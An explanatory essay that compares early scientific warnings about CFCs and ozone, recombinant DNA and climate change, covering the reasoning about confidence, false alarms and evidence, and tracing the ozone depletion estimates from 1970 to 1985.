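# Scientists who warned of technological catastrophe before consensus formed: ozone, recombinant DNA, climate, and what they suggest for AI

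## Three warnings and how to compare them

In the 1970s and 1980s, before most of their colleagues agreed, scientists in three fields publicly warned that a technology might do serious harm. Two chemists warned about the ozone layer, a committee of molecular biologists about experiments on DNA, and a climatologist about global warming. Writers on AI risk now look to such episodes for precedents. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares the DNA episode with the present argument over AI. The value of each precedent depends on what the scientists were confident about and what evidence supported that confidence, and the three cases differ a good deal on both.

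### The three episodes

On 28 June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the inert gases that manufacturers then put in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. They calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light. Scientists already worried about the ozone layer, but mainly because of supersonic aircraft, and almost nobody had suspected CFCs. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first mapped their spread through the atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard", a claim he later found to be completely wrong (Lawrence Hall of Science, *A Mystery Solved*). *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) suggests that scientists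 overlooked the danger partly because CFC molecules are simple and chemists knew their structure well, which gave an illusion of perfect knowledge.

Four weeks later eleven biologists, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). It warned about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The biologists feared that bacteria carrying the new molecules might spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects, and they asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. It is harder to say what the field believed in this case, because the technique was only a year or two old and there were hardly any data on its hazards. Several laboratories were already planning to extend it to viral and animal DNA.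 The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested, but that all of them observed the moratorium, or temporary halt.

The climate warning came fourteen years later, on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified before a US Senate committee. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) said that the world had warmed by more than chance would explain, and that the greenhouse effect, the trapping of heat by gases such as carbon dioxide, was very probably the cause. Hansen differed from other climatologists mainly in how firmly he spoke. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reported that scientists around the world had speculated about the same link, but it called his statement the most definitive yet.

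### Terms

All three were early warnings, meaning that scientists said publicly that a technology might cause serious harm before most of their field agreed. Consensus is broad agreement among the relevant specialists, usually recorded in an official assessment. The mechanism is the chain of causes leading from the technology to the harm. For example, CFCs from spray cans rise to the stratosphere, where they cause ozone loss.

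Natural variability is the rise and fall of temperatures and ozone levels without human influence. Detection means showing that an observed change is too large to be natural variability, and attribution means showing what caused it. Hansen briefly described both tests in his testimony. The warming must exceed natural variability (detection), and its size and pattern must fit the greenhouse mechanism (attribution). A change that passes the first test may still have some other cause.

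A false alarm is a warning of a harm that later evidence shows was not there. A lack of evidence for the harm is not enough to call a warning a false alarm. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) describes how the British government, during the epidemic of the cattle disease BSE, kept citing the lack of evidence of danger as if it showed safety, when nobody was looking for such evidence.

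*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen (an environmental scientist, not the climatologist) and Joel Tickner, sets a demanding standard for the related idea of a regulatory false positive. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", a band that starts at 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. If scientists raised an alarm and no regulator acted, the case does not count. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of this analysis label many highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has some merit, because a strict standard will leave some false alarms out of the count, but a loose one would dismiss warnings about harms that take decades to appear. The opposite of a false alarm is a missed warning, a sound warning that nobody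 acted on in time.

### Five things a scientist can be confident about

A headline that says scientists are "99 percent sure" leaves open what they are sure of. There are at least five candidates:

- that the mechanism is real
- how large the effect will be
- that the effect has already begun
- that it will do serious harm
- that action is justified now

A homeowner notices a gutter dripping onto a timber wall. She can be almost certain that wet timber rots, but much less certain how much of this wall will rot in ten years, since that depends on the rain, the paint and how much water gets behind the boards. To learn whether rot has started, she needs a moisture meter, and even then a high reading may only reflect recent rain. The harm depends on which piece of wood is wet. She can repair trim with filler, but if the post under the upper floor rots, the floor may collapse.

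Whether to act is also a separate question. A new gutter bracket is cheap, so she should fit one today even though she is unsure about nearly everything else. Opening up the wall costs thousands, so waiting for the meter may be sensible. If a demolition crew is coming in the spring, she would be right to do nothing, even if she is certain that the wall is rotting.

Confidence in one of the five therefore gives limited support to the others, and the three warnings relied on different ones. Molina and Rowland were confident about the mechanism and had calculated roughly how much chlorine it would release, but had no measurements of ozone loss. Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", but still asked for action. Hansen's figure of 99 percent was his confidence that the warming was a real trend, which is a claim about detection.

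Unlike the other four claims, the claim that action is justified now depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, as well as on evidence. The European Environment Agency lists several levels of proof that institutions have used. Criminal courts require proof beyond all reasonable doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used the balance of evidence in 1995. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could take precautions on a scientific suspicion of risk, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. Two people who read the evidence on a chemical in the same way could disagree about banning it because they required different levels of proof.

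It may also be impossible to estimate how likely the harm is. The agency separates three conditions: risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability; uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities; and ignorance, where some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The agency's example of ignorance is CFCs before 1974, which fits well because experts surveyed in 1970 could not have given a probability for a danger none of them had imagined. Recombinant DNA in 1974 looks more like uncertainty, since the biologists could describe what might go wrong but had almost no basis for estimating how likely it was.

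### Justified warnings and correct warnings

A warning is correct if the harm turns out to be real, and justified if the evidence at the time supported it as strongly as the scientists stated it. Warnings often meet only one of these standards. Someone who campaigned against spray cans in 1965 because they disliked the smell would have been correct about the cans but had no justification.

More often, a sound warning looks mistaken. Suppose scientists warn of a 10 percent risk, and the evidence supports exactly that figure. Nine times out of ten no harm will follow, and the warning will look foolish to anyone who checks only the outcome. But one uneventful outcome is weak evidence against the estimate. If a rival had put the same risk at 1 percent, that outcome would have had a 90 percent chance on the first estimate and a 99 percent chance on the second, so it favours the rival's estimate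 by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It would take about thirty independent warnings of this kind, all without harm, to favour the lower estimate by 17 to 1.

Something similar happened in 1976, when a new influenza virus appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978). One man died, thirteen fell ill and up to 500 were infected. The virus was related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under fifty had antibodies against it. The last two major shifts in the flu virus, in 1957 and 1968, had each brought a pandemic. On 10 March, federal immunization advisers met to consider what to do. According to *Sencer Decides*, the book's chapter on the meeting, none of them thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible, and most privately put it between 2 and 20 percent. These figures are recollections from later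 interviews, and nobody debated them at the meeting.

That silence mattered because the range is wide. In the simplest calculation, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. At a probability of 20 percent, the loss has to be more than five times the cost, and at 2 percent, more than fifty times. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting everyone, but got no answer, which Neustadt and Fineberg regard as a lost opportunity. The government went ahead, and by the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, no pandemic appeared and the credibility of public health suffered.

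Hansen and Tickner class the episode as a regulatory false positive, and on their definition that seems right. But a warning can be justified even if it turns out to be a false alarm and leads to a poor decision. Given what the advisers knew in March, it was fair to say "a pandemic is possible and we should prepare". The weaker step was going from making vaccine to giving it to everybody, with no agreed point at which to stop.

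Berg later made much the same distinction about the DNA letter. In a 2007 remark that AI Impacts quotes, he said the scientists had "overestimated the risks" but had no data to go on, and had been sensible to be cautious.

Reassurances should be judged the same way as warnings. When Lovelock wrote of "no conceivable hazard", the measurements in the same paper showed CFCs building up in the air, and nobody had worked out where they would end up. "No known hazard" would have been fair, but the stronger phrase went beyond the evidence of 1973, whatever happened later. Schummer points out that hindsight distorts this kind of judgement, because once someone has found a danger, it can look so obvious that people wonder how everyone else missed it.

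Outcomes still matter. If a group's warnings always seem reasonable on paper but never come true, the group is probably overstating its case. But it takes many warnings to show this, and any single warning is usually better judged by what the scientists knew when they gave it.

### Timeline, 1970 to 1995

Most of the ozone dates below come from Schummer; the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* adds the European agreement of 1979. Rowland (1995) recalls in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that the ozone work was circulating among specialists before it appeared in print. The moratorium on DNA experiments led to a conference at Asilomar, California. The conference's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), addressed whether the moratorium should end.

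| Date | Subject | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Ozone | Paul Crutzen proposes that nitrogen oxides destroy stratospheric ozone |
| 1971 | Ozone | Harold Johnston extends the concern to supersonic aircraft |
| 1972 | DNA | Berg's group joins DNA from a tumour virus to bacterial DNA; Berg then shelves a plan to put it into living bacteria |
| 1973 | Ozone | Lovelock publishes measurements of CFCs over the Atlantic |
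| 1973 | DNA | Scientists at a Gordon Research Conference ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards |
| April 1974 | Ozone | Rowland visits Crutzen in Stockholm, having sent a preprint of the CFC paper |
| April 1974 | DNA | Berg convenes a small group at MIT, which produces the letter |
| 28 June 1974 | Ozone | *Nature* publishes Molina and Rowland's paper |
| 26 July 1974 | DNA | *Science* publishes the Berg letter |
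| September 1974 | Ozone | Rowland gives a press conference at an American Chemical Society meeting |
| February 1975 | DNA | The Asilomar conference meets |
| December 1978 | Ozone | The United States bans "nonessential" CFC sprays |
| 1979 | Ozone | The European Community adopts a voluntary limit on CFC production |
| 22 March 1985 | Ozone | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, a framework for later rules |
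| 16 May 1985 | Ozone | British researchers publish the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1987 | Ozone | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, with binding limits on CFCs |
| 1988 | Ozone | Ground-station records first confirm a global loss of ozone |
| 23 June 1988 | Climate | Hansen testifies to the Senate |
| 1995 | Climate | The IPCC judges that the balance of evidence suggests a human influence on climate |
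| December 1995 | Ozone | Rowland, Molina and Crutzen receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry |

The dates do not follow the order of the five claims. The United States restricted CFC sprays nearly ten years before anyone confirmed a global loss of ozone, and biologists stopped their experiments with no evidence that harm had begun. Hansen gave his warning only after a warming trend had appeared in the temperature record, and the IPCC cautiously endorsed his claim seven years later.

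## The ozone warnings of 1970 to 1975

### Supersonic aircraft

The warning about CFCs grew out of an earlier argument about aircraft. In 1970 the United States government was paying for two prototype supersonic transports and planned to help pay for a fleet of about 500. The planes would cruise about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where air mixes so slowly between levels that exhaust can stay for years. Most critics objected to the cost or the sonic boom, but a few scientists asked what the exhaust would do to ozone.

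To answer, they had to know what removes ozone naturally. Ozone is oxygen with three atoms to the molecule (O₃) instead of two (O₂). Ultraviolet light splits O₂ into single atoms, and each atom joins another O₂ to make ozone. Scientists had long assumed that ozone disappears mainly by reacting with a loose oxygen atom, which turns both back into O₂. By the late 1960s it was clear that this reaction is too slow to balance the supply. Crutzen (1970), in *The influence of nitrogen oxides on the atmospheric ozone content*, proposed that two nitrogen oxides, NO and NO₂, account for most of the loss between about 25 and 40 kilometres. They remove ozone in a loop:

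- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the NO used in the first, so NO acts as a catalyst and a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. Crutzen estimated that at 35 kilometres the loop destroyed nearly sixty times as much ozone as the direct reaction with oxygen atoms. He had no stratospheric measurements of the two gases, so he took their levels from other scientists' calculations. His best evidence was indirect. Researchers had detected nitric acid, which nitrogen oxides should form, in the stratosphere in roughly the amounts he expected. Without mentioning aircraft, he concluded that there was a "distinct possibility" that nitrogen oxides were very important, and he called for measurements.

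Jet engines also emit nitrogen oxides. Participants in a 1970 study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated how much the fleet would add to the stratosphere and concluded that the amount "may be neglected". They worried more about water vapour. In March 1971 a government advisory board brought experts together in Boulder, Colorado. Harold Johnston, a Berkeley chemist who disagreed with the majority there, recalled twenty years later that nobody at the meeting mentioned Crutzen's paper, and that the participants heavily voted down a motion that the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone may not be neglected (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991, *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*). In 1971 he thanked the other participants for their "constructive opposition".

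Johnston had studied the reactions of nitrogen oxides since the 1940s. Three months after the meeting he published a long report, *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides* (Johnston, 1971). Nobody could calculate how exhaust would spread through the stratosphere, so he worked out the ozone loss for a wide range of cases, with eleven assumed levels of natural nitrogen oxides and six assumed depths for the exhaust layer. For one plausible natural level, the worldwide loss was 3 percent if the exhaust stayed in a layer one kilometre deep and 23 percent if it spread through ten kilometres. Over busy routes such as the North Atlantic, where he assumed ten times as much exhaust, the loss reached 50 percent. In the 1991 review he summed up the worldwide estimate as 13 percent, plus or minus 10.

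In 1971, however, he used a different number in the abstract, writing that 30 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides would reduce the ozone column "by about a factor of two". That concentration was close to what he expected over the busiest routes and about ten times his expected global average. Anyone who read only the abstract could easily have mistaken the regional figure for a global one.

The emissions were also uncertain. General Electric's engineers had suggested that the exhaust would contain 1,000 parts per million of nitric oxide. Johnston used 350, and other experts gave him figures from 50 to 1,600. He was nearly certain of the chemistry, but he acknowledged that the nitrogen oxides might turn into nitric acid faster than anyone thought, or that the engines might be cleaner.

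Someone leaked a draft of Johnston's article for *Science* to the *New York Times*. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), the draft included the charge that the fleet would let through enough radiation to cause blindness. In his report, Johnston wrote that such effects were well outside his field and asked biologists to study them. Congress ended the aircraft programme in 1971. The ozone warning deserves little credit for this, because it came up late in a debate that was mostly about money and noise.

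Nobody ever tested the prediction, because the fleet was never built and the thirteen Concordes in service by 1991 were too few to affect ozone worldwide. The warning was not a false alarm, though. That year Johnston and colleagues reported that a newer model still gave a loss of about 15 percent for a fleet with similar fuel use flying at 20 kilometres, and much less for aircraft flying lower.

The concern about aircraft exhaust produced a body of research. Congress ordered a study that cost the Department of Transportation $21 million directly and other agencies an estimated $60 million. More than a dozen groups estimated how much ozone the exhaust would destroy, and when researchers identified another catalyst of ozone loss in 1974, several of these groups could add it to their models.

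### How CFCs reach the stratosphere

The second catalyst came from gases that chemists had chosen for their stability. In the late 1920s a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley looked for a refrigerant that would not burn, poison anyone or break down. They settled on CFCs, and commercial production began in 1931. By the 1970s the two most important were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975), a review in the magazine *Physics Today*, reported that about half of their output went into spray cans and another quarter into refrigeration.

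As McLinden and Huber recount in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (2020), Lovelock and his colleagues reported measurements in 1973 showing that nearly all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever produced was still in the atmosphere. They wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and the gases suited this because nothing seemed to remove them. Lovelock had thought them harmless for the same reason. But a gas that nothing removes will eventually reach altitudes where conditions differ from those at the ground.

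Rowland saw this as a problem in chemistry. In 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive tracers since 1956, to let him study what would happen to CFC-11. Rowland (1995) recalled in his Nobel lecture that the commission agreed on condition that he move some money from his existing projects. Molina, who had just joined him as a postdoctoral researcher, worked on the study with him.

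They first looked for a sink, meaning any process that takes the gas out of the air. They considered the obvious candidates in the lower atmosphere and rejected each of them:

- **Rain.** CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out.
- **Sunlight.** CFCs do not absorb light of wavelengths longer than 290 nanometres, and very little shorter light gets down through the ozone layer.
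- **Hydroxyl (OH).** This reactive fragment of water helps to remove methane and many other gases, but it would take far too much energy for it to pull a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
- **The oceans.** The few measurements available suggested that surface water and air were already in balance, which gave no sign of a large flow into the sea.
- **Living things.** CFCs are almost unknown in nature, so there was little evidence either way, but Molina and Rowland thought rapid removal unlikely.

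Molina and Rowland's argument by elimination could have failed if they had missed a sink, but they had a partial answer to this. By comparing total production with the amount in the air, they could tell that one of the gases must last more than 10 years and the other more than 30, whatever the sinks were. That is long enough for a good deal of gas to reach the stratosphere.

Above about 20 kilometres, CFCs are exposed to ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, a band that oxygen and ozone only partly block. Molina and Rowland extended the laboratory measurements of how strongly CFCs absorb this light, and calculated how fast the molecules would break up. A molecule of CFC-11 would survive for about 40 days at 30 kilometres, but for about ten years at 20 kilometres. CFC-12 would last ten times as long at either height. Most of the destruction would therefore happen between 25 and 35 kilometres,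 where there is plenty of ozone. Because the gases rise to that height slowly, Molina and Rowland put their average lifetime at 40 to 150 years, a range that allows for uncertainty about how fast air moves upwards.

### The chlorine cycle

When ultraviolet light breaks up a CFC molecule, it frees a chlorine atom, which starts a loop very like the one Crutzen had described:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

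Overall, an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom become two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom is free to start again. Each round destroys one ozone molecule and probably prevents another, which the loose oxygen atom would have formed.

The number of rounds a chlorine atom completes depends on what else it meets. If it meets methane instead of ozone, it can take a hydrogen atom and become hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not react with ozone. Molina and Rowland noted that chlorine reacts with methane only about a thousandth as readily as with ozone, and that at some heights the relative amounts of the two gases make the methane reaction ten times rarer still. If the chance of the methane reaction is one in a thousand each round, a chlorine atom will on average destroy about a thousand ozone molecules first. Lubkin gives the same figure.

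Even then, the chlorine stops only temporarily, because hydroxyl can react with HCl and release the chlorine atom to destroy ozone again. Chlorine leaves the stratosphere for good only when HCl or ClO drifts down into the lower atmosphere. Rowland later estimated, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbon*, that a single chlorine atom can remove 100,000 ozone molecules. The two figures are compatible if a typical atom is captured and released about a hundred times.

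Some rounds of the chlorine cycle cause no net loss of ozone. ClO can react with nitric oxide instead of an oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine and makes NO₂. If sunlight then splits the NO₂, the released oxygen atom forms a new ozone molecule. Molina and Rowland calculated that this path was often about as fast as the reaction with an oxygen atom. A model therefore had to include nitrogen chemistry as well as chlorine chemistry to estimate ozone loss, and an error in either would change the estimate.

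Rowland (1987) acknowledged that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the chlorine loop before he and Molina did, earlier in 1973, but had not yet published their paper. NASA also knew of a possible source of the chlorine. A report it had commissioned that year found that exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle would release chlorine in the stratosphere. Lambright writes that the Johnson Space Center suppressed the finding until NASA headquarters overruled it. Molina and Rowland's contribution was to identify a much larger source, chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in use worldwide.

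### The first estimates

Later accounts disagree about how much ozone loss Molina and Rowland first predicted. In their June 1974 paper, they gave no percentage for CFCs but compared them with supersonic aircraft. World production in 1972 was about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.5 million tonnes of CFC-12. At that rate, once the gases were breaking up as fast as factories made them, they would release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second for each square centimetre of Earth's surface. Other scientists had estimated that the same flow of nitric oxide from supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 6 percent. Since ClO reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than NO₂ does, chlorine might well destroy more ozone.

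Rowland and Molina (1975) gave their own percentages in a longer paper, *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*. They calculated that CFCs had already reduced ozone by about 1 percent, and that the loss would grow to 15 or 20 percent if emissions continued indefinitely at the current rate. The second figure is the steady-state depletion, reached after emissions have stayed constant for many decades.

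In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production. If the average lifetime of CFCs is 100 years, the amount will level off at 100 years' worth, or twenty times as much. By this rough calculation, a 1 percent loss of ozone would grow to 20 percent, and most of the predicted harm would come from CFCs that nobody had yet released.

Cicerone, Stolarski and Walters (1974), in *Stratospheric Ozone Destruction by Man-Made Chlorofluoromethanes*, calculated that, at then-current usage, chlorine would be destroying ozone faster than all the natural processes by 1985 or 1990. This prediction is about the rate of destruction, so it is not necessarily worse than a loss of 15 or 20 percent. Sunlight would keep making new ozone, and the reactions that remove ozone slow down as it becomes scarcer, so the total would settle at a lower level rather than run out.

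By October 1975 at least five groups had run full one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air, and another had used a two-dimensional model. Lubkin reports that all the results agreed to within a factor of about two. With emissions held at the 1972 rate, some models gave a final ozone loss of about 7 percent or more. Rowland told her he stood by his original prediction of 7 to 13 percent at that rate.

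That range is lower than the 15 or 20 percent he had published a few months earlier. Part of the difference may come from the base year, because production was growing by nearly 9 percent a year. New laboratory measurements probably account for some of the rest. In the autumn of 1974 chemists revised the rate at which hydroxyl frees chlorine from HCl, which raised the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.4. They then revised two other rates, which together roughly halved it. Rowland thought these changes left the prediction essentially where it was, but by his own figures they cut it by about 30 percent. That cut was small next to the other uncertainties, but it came from three new measurements in a year, and many rates had yet to be measured well.

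The agreement between groups made an arithmetical mistake unlikely, because the teams did their own calculations of sunlight and handled the chemistry in different ways. But it was less encouraging than it looks, because they relied on much the same laboratory data, and a reaction missing from one team's list would be missing from everyone's. Molina and Rowland had pointed out one such gap. Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and they wrote that essentially nothing was known about reactions on particles in the stratosphere. Reactions of this kind later turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

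### The cost of waiting

Molina and Rowland saw from the start that the damage would lag behind the emissions. The simplest way to see how far is to treat the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. If factories add gas at a constant rate and each molecule survives for an average of T years, then after t years the amount has reached this fraction of its final level:

1 − exp(−t/T)

With a lifetime of 100 years, the gas would reach 1 − exp(−30/100), or about 26 percent, of its final level after 30 years, and half its final level after 69 years. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 40 to 150 years for the lifetime. After 30 years, the gas would reach 53 percent of its final level if the lifetime were 40 years and 18 percent if it were 150.

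If the final loss of ozone is 15 percent and the loss at any time is proportional to the amount of gas, ozone will be down by about 4 percent after 30 years of steady emissions. That decline would have been hard to distinguish from natural variability, and the 1 percent loss that models estimated for 1975 was far too small to detect. At middle latitudes, ozone varied by an average of 10 percent from day to day in winter and by 25 percent between seasons. Averages over large areas are steadier, but ozone over the whole Northern Hemisphere had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by about 2 percent, and many scientists attributed these changes mainly to natural causes.

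If governments wait until the loss reaches 4 percent and then stop all emissions at once, about three-quarters of the gas in the box model is still there 30 years later, and more than a third after a century. If they had stopped after 10 years instead, the loss would have been about 1.4 percent.

In the real atmosphere, unlike in the box, gas released at the ground takes years to climb to 25 or 30 kilometres, so ozone would go on falling after emissions stopped. The federal report that Lubkin summarises estimated that ozone would reach its lowest level ten or more years later. The calculations gave an eventual loss of 1.3 to 3 percent even if no more CFCs had entered the air after 1975. Rowland and Molina also concluded that if people stopped releasing CFCs only after they could observe the depletion, it would get worse for some time and remain significant for a century or more.

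Growth in production made the problem larger. At nearly 9 percent a year, production doubles in a little over eight years. If the gas took eight years to rise, the ozone layer would be responding to only about half of the gas already in the air below it.

If the prediction was right, waiting for visible damage would allow further ozone loss, and the size of that loss could be estimated from the same lifetimes and emission figures as the warning. This reasoning does not show that the predicted loss was real, since a long period without visible damage would be equally consistent with no effect.

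### What scientists had measured

The case against CFCs was a chain of claims, each supported by different evidence. The evidence for several of them grew stronger in the sixteen months between the first paper and Lubkin's review.

| Claim | June 1974 | October 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere | Measured | Measured |
| Ultraviolet light can break them up | Measured in the laboratory | Measured in the laboratory |
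| Chlorine destroys ozone in a loop | Reaction rates measured in the laboratory | Some rates revised |
| CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up there | Calculated | Measurements at different heights fit the calculation |
| The stratosphere contains chlorine compounds | No published measurements | HCl measured, increasing with height |
| ClO is present in the stratosphere | Calculated | Not yet observed |
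| CFCs will cause a large loss of ozone | Inferred from the aircraft estimates | Calculated by several groups |
| CFCs have already reduced ozone | Not observed | Not observed |

Measurements of CFCs at different heights tested the idea that sunlight destroys them in the stratosphere. On Molina and Rowland's figures, CFC-11 breaks up about ten times faster than CFC-12, so it should disappear at a lower altitude. Two groups sent instruments up on balloons and aircraft and found that it did. If the gases had stayed evenly mixed all the way up, that would have been evidence against the idea.

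The HCl measurements were weaker evidence. Alan Lazrus of the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that HCl's share of the air increased with altitude, as the mechanism predicts if chlorine is released high up. But other compounds, such as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloride, also release chlorine there, so the trend did not show how much of the chlorine came from CFCs.

On another set of flights, two researchers at a federal laboratory in New York found amounts of CFC-11 in the stratosphere that suggested a half-life of 15 to 30 years. That is an average lifetime of about 22 to 43 years, at or below the bottom of Molina and Rowland's range. The effect on ozone depended on why the lifetime was shorter. If the gas was reaching the stratosphere faster, the damage would come sooner but the final release of chlorine would be the same, because in a steady state as much gas must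 break up each year as factories produce. If some unknown process was removing CFCs lower down, less chlorine would reach the ozone layer and the final ozone loss would be smaller.

The most important missing measurement was of ClO. Both steps of the loop involve it, so finding it at the predicted heights would have been much more direct evidence that chlorine was reacting with ozone in the stratosphere as it did in laboratory experiments and computer models.

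The further claim that a thinner ozone layer would cause harm rested on biology. Lubkin describes two kinds of evidence. Non-melanoma skin cancers become more common towards the equator, where ultraviolet light is stronger, and scientists had caused skin cancer in animals by exposing them to extra ultraviolet. The link with latitude would be weak evidence on its own, since people in sunny places also live differently, but the animal experiments made a causal link more plausible. The effects on crops and wildlife were much less certain.

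Even a small lasting drop in average ozone raises the total dose of ultraviolet that everyone receives over a lifetime, whereas natural ups and downs largely cancel out. Some people nevertheless argued that ozone varied so much naturally that a small additional loss could not matter. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had worked on the aircraft question, compared this argument to saying that nobody should try to prevent car accidents because they cause only a small percentage of deaths.

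### The first responses

In their June 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland wrote that the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine, and that current CFC emissions would probably exceed that limit in the long run. They called for better estimates of the limit "in the immediate future" but did not ask for any restriction on CFCs. Rowland recalled that the paper went almost unnoticed.

That changed in September, when the American Chemical Society organised a press conference at its national meeting. Molina and Rowland had spent the summer writing a 150-page report for the Atomic Energy Commission. They brought five copies, and within a few weeks about 250 more had gone out. Environmentalists called for an immediate ban. In late October the National Academy of Sciences hurriedly set up a panel of five, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the matter was. The panel's chairman, Don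 Hunten, suggested that Rowland publish the report in a journal. Hunten and the journal's editor counted it as already refereed because Hunten and others had read it, so the paper with the 15 to 20 percent estimate did not go through the usual review. Rowland was also helping to assess the urgency of his own warning. This was perhaps hard to avoid with so few specialists available. At Senate hearings in December, the committee's chairman said that perhaps no more than a hundred scientists in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere.

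The same senator, Frank Moss, observed that theory pointed to a real problem but that there was little experimental evidence for it. Nearly everyone could agree on more research, and in June 1975 Congress told NASA to carry it out. The Ford administration wanted the results before it imposed any regulations.

Other scientists mostly responded by doing the calculation themselves or by looking for the chemicals. In July 1975 another Academy panel published a preliminary report with a long list of measurements to make. Its members accepted the argument about delay and warned that if people waited for a measured loss of ozone, it would be too late to prevent more drastic effects. They took no position on restricting CFCs.

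A federal task force had gone further the month before. It called CFC emissions a "legitimate cause for concern" and recommended limiting CFC-11 and CFC-12 to closed systems and the refilling of existing equipment, unless new evidence removed the concern. In effect, this put the burden of proof on opponents of the restrictions. If the Academy's full study agreed, the rules could take effect by January 1978.

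Industry wanted evidence of harm before it stopped production. On 30 June 1975 DuPont, the leading manufacturer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ran an advertisement that covered most of a page in the *New York Times*. The company promised to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It also said that there was no experimental evidence that they had done so, and that even if the theory was right, nothing significant would happen in the three years needed to find out.

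Nineteen CFC manufacturers, six of them American, jointly funded a research programme under a DuPont scientist and expected to commit between $1 million and $1.2 million by the end of 1975. The federal government spent $14.2 million on related work in that fiscal year. The companies funded work on sensible questions, including how to detect ClO. They also had a great deal to lose. Lambright puts the size of the CFC industry at $8 billion.

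DuPont's statement that nobody had observed a loss was accurate, and its argument about three years is better than it may seem. In the box model with a lifetime of 100 years, three years of constant emissions add about 3 percent of the final amount of gas. If the final ozone loss is 15 or 20 percent, those three years account for about half a percentage point. Much of that loss would last for a century, but someone who thought the theory might well be wrong could reasonably have accepted it to get a clear answer.

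DuPont's advertisement seemed to leave open whether "reputable evidence" meant a measured fall in ozone or the discovery of ClO at the right heights and firm figures for the reaction rates. Three years was a realistic schedule for the chemistry but not nearly enough to measure a fall in ozone, because on the theory's own figures natural variability would hide the loss for much longer. The Academy panel's list was more specific. Its high priorities included measuring chlorine atoms and ClO at different heights, and the rates at which ClO reacts with oxygen atoms and nitric oxide.

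## How the ozone estimates moved after 1975

### Four estimates in eight years

On 13 September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences published the full study that the federal task force had been waiting for, summarised in *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). The study's panel calculated that continued use of CFCs would eventually reduce ozone by 7.5 percent. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that in 1979 a panel under Harold Schiff of York University in Toronto more than doubled the estimate to 16.5 percent, with half of the loss expected within thirty years. The estimate then fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

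Accounts of the 1982 figure differ slightly. The Christian Science Monitor gave it as 5 to 9 percent in a 1984 editorial, *Ozone less endangered*. The World Meteorological Organization and NASA had reached the same range in a 1981 assessment, and the Academy's committee used drafts of that work. Ralph Cicerone, a consultant to the committee, put the loss at "perhaps 6 percent" in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). But the committee chairmen cautioned in the report's preface that the appendices do not necessarily give the committees' views, so the range is the better figure to quote.

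The 1984 range did not overlap with the 1982 one. In 1985 an international assessment again put the loss at 5 to 9 percent, depending on the model. The studies assumed slightly different emissions, but the differences were too small to explain the jumps. The ranges were too narrow because they did not account for possible errors in the reaction rates the models shared.

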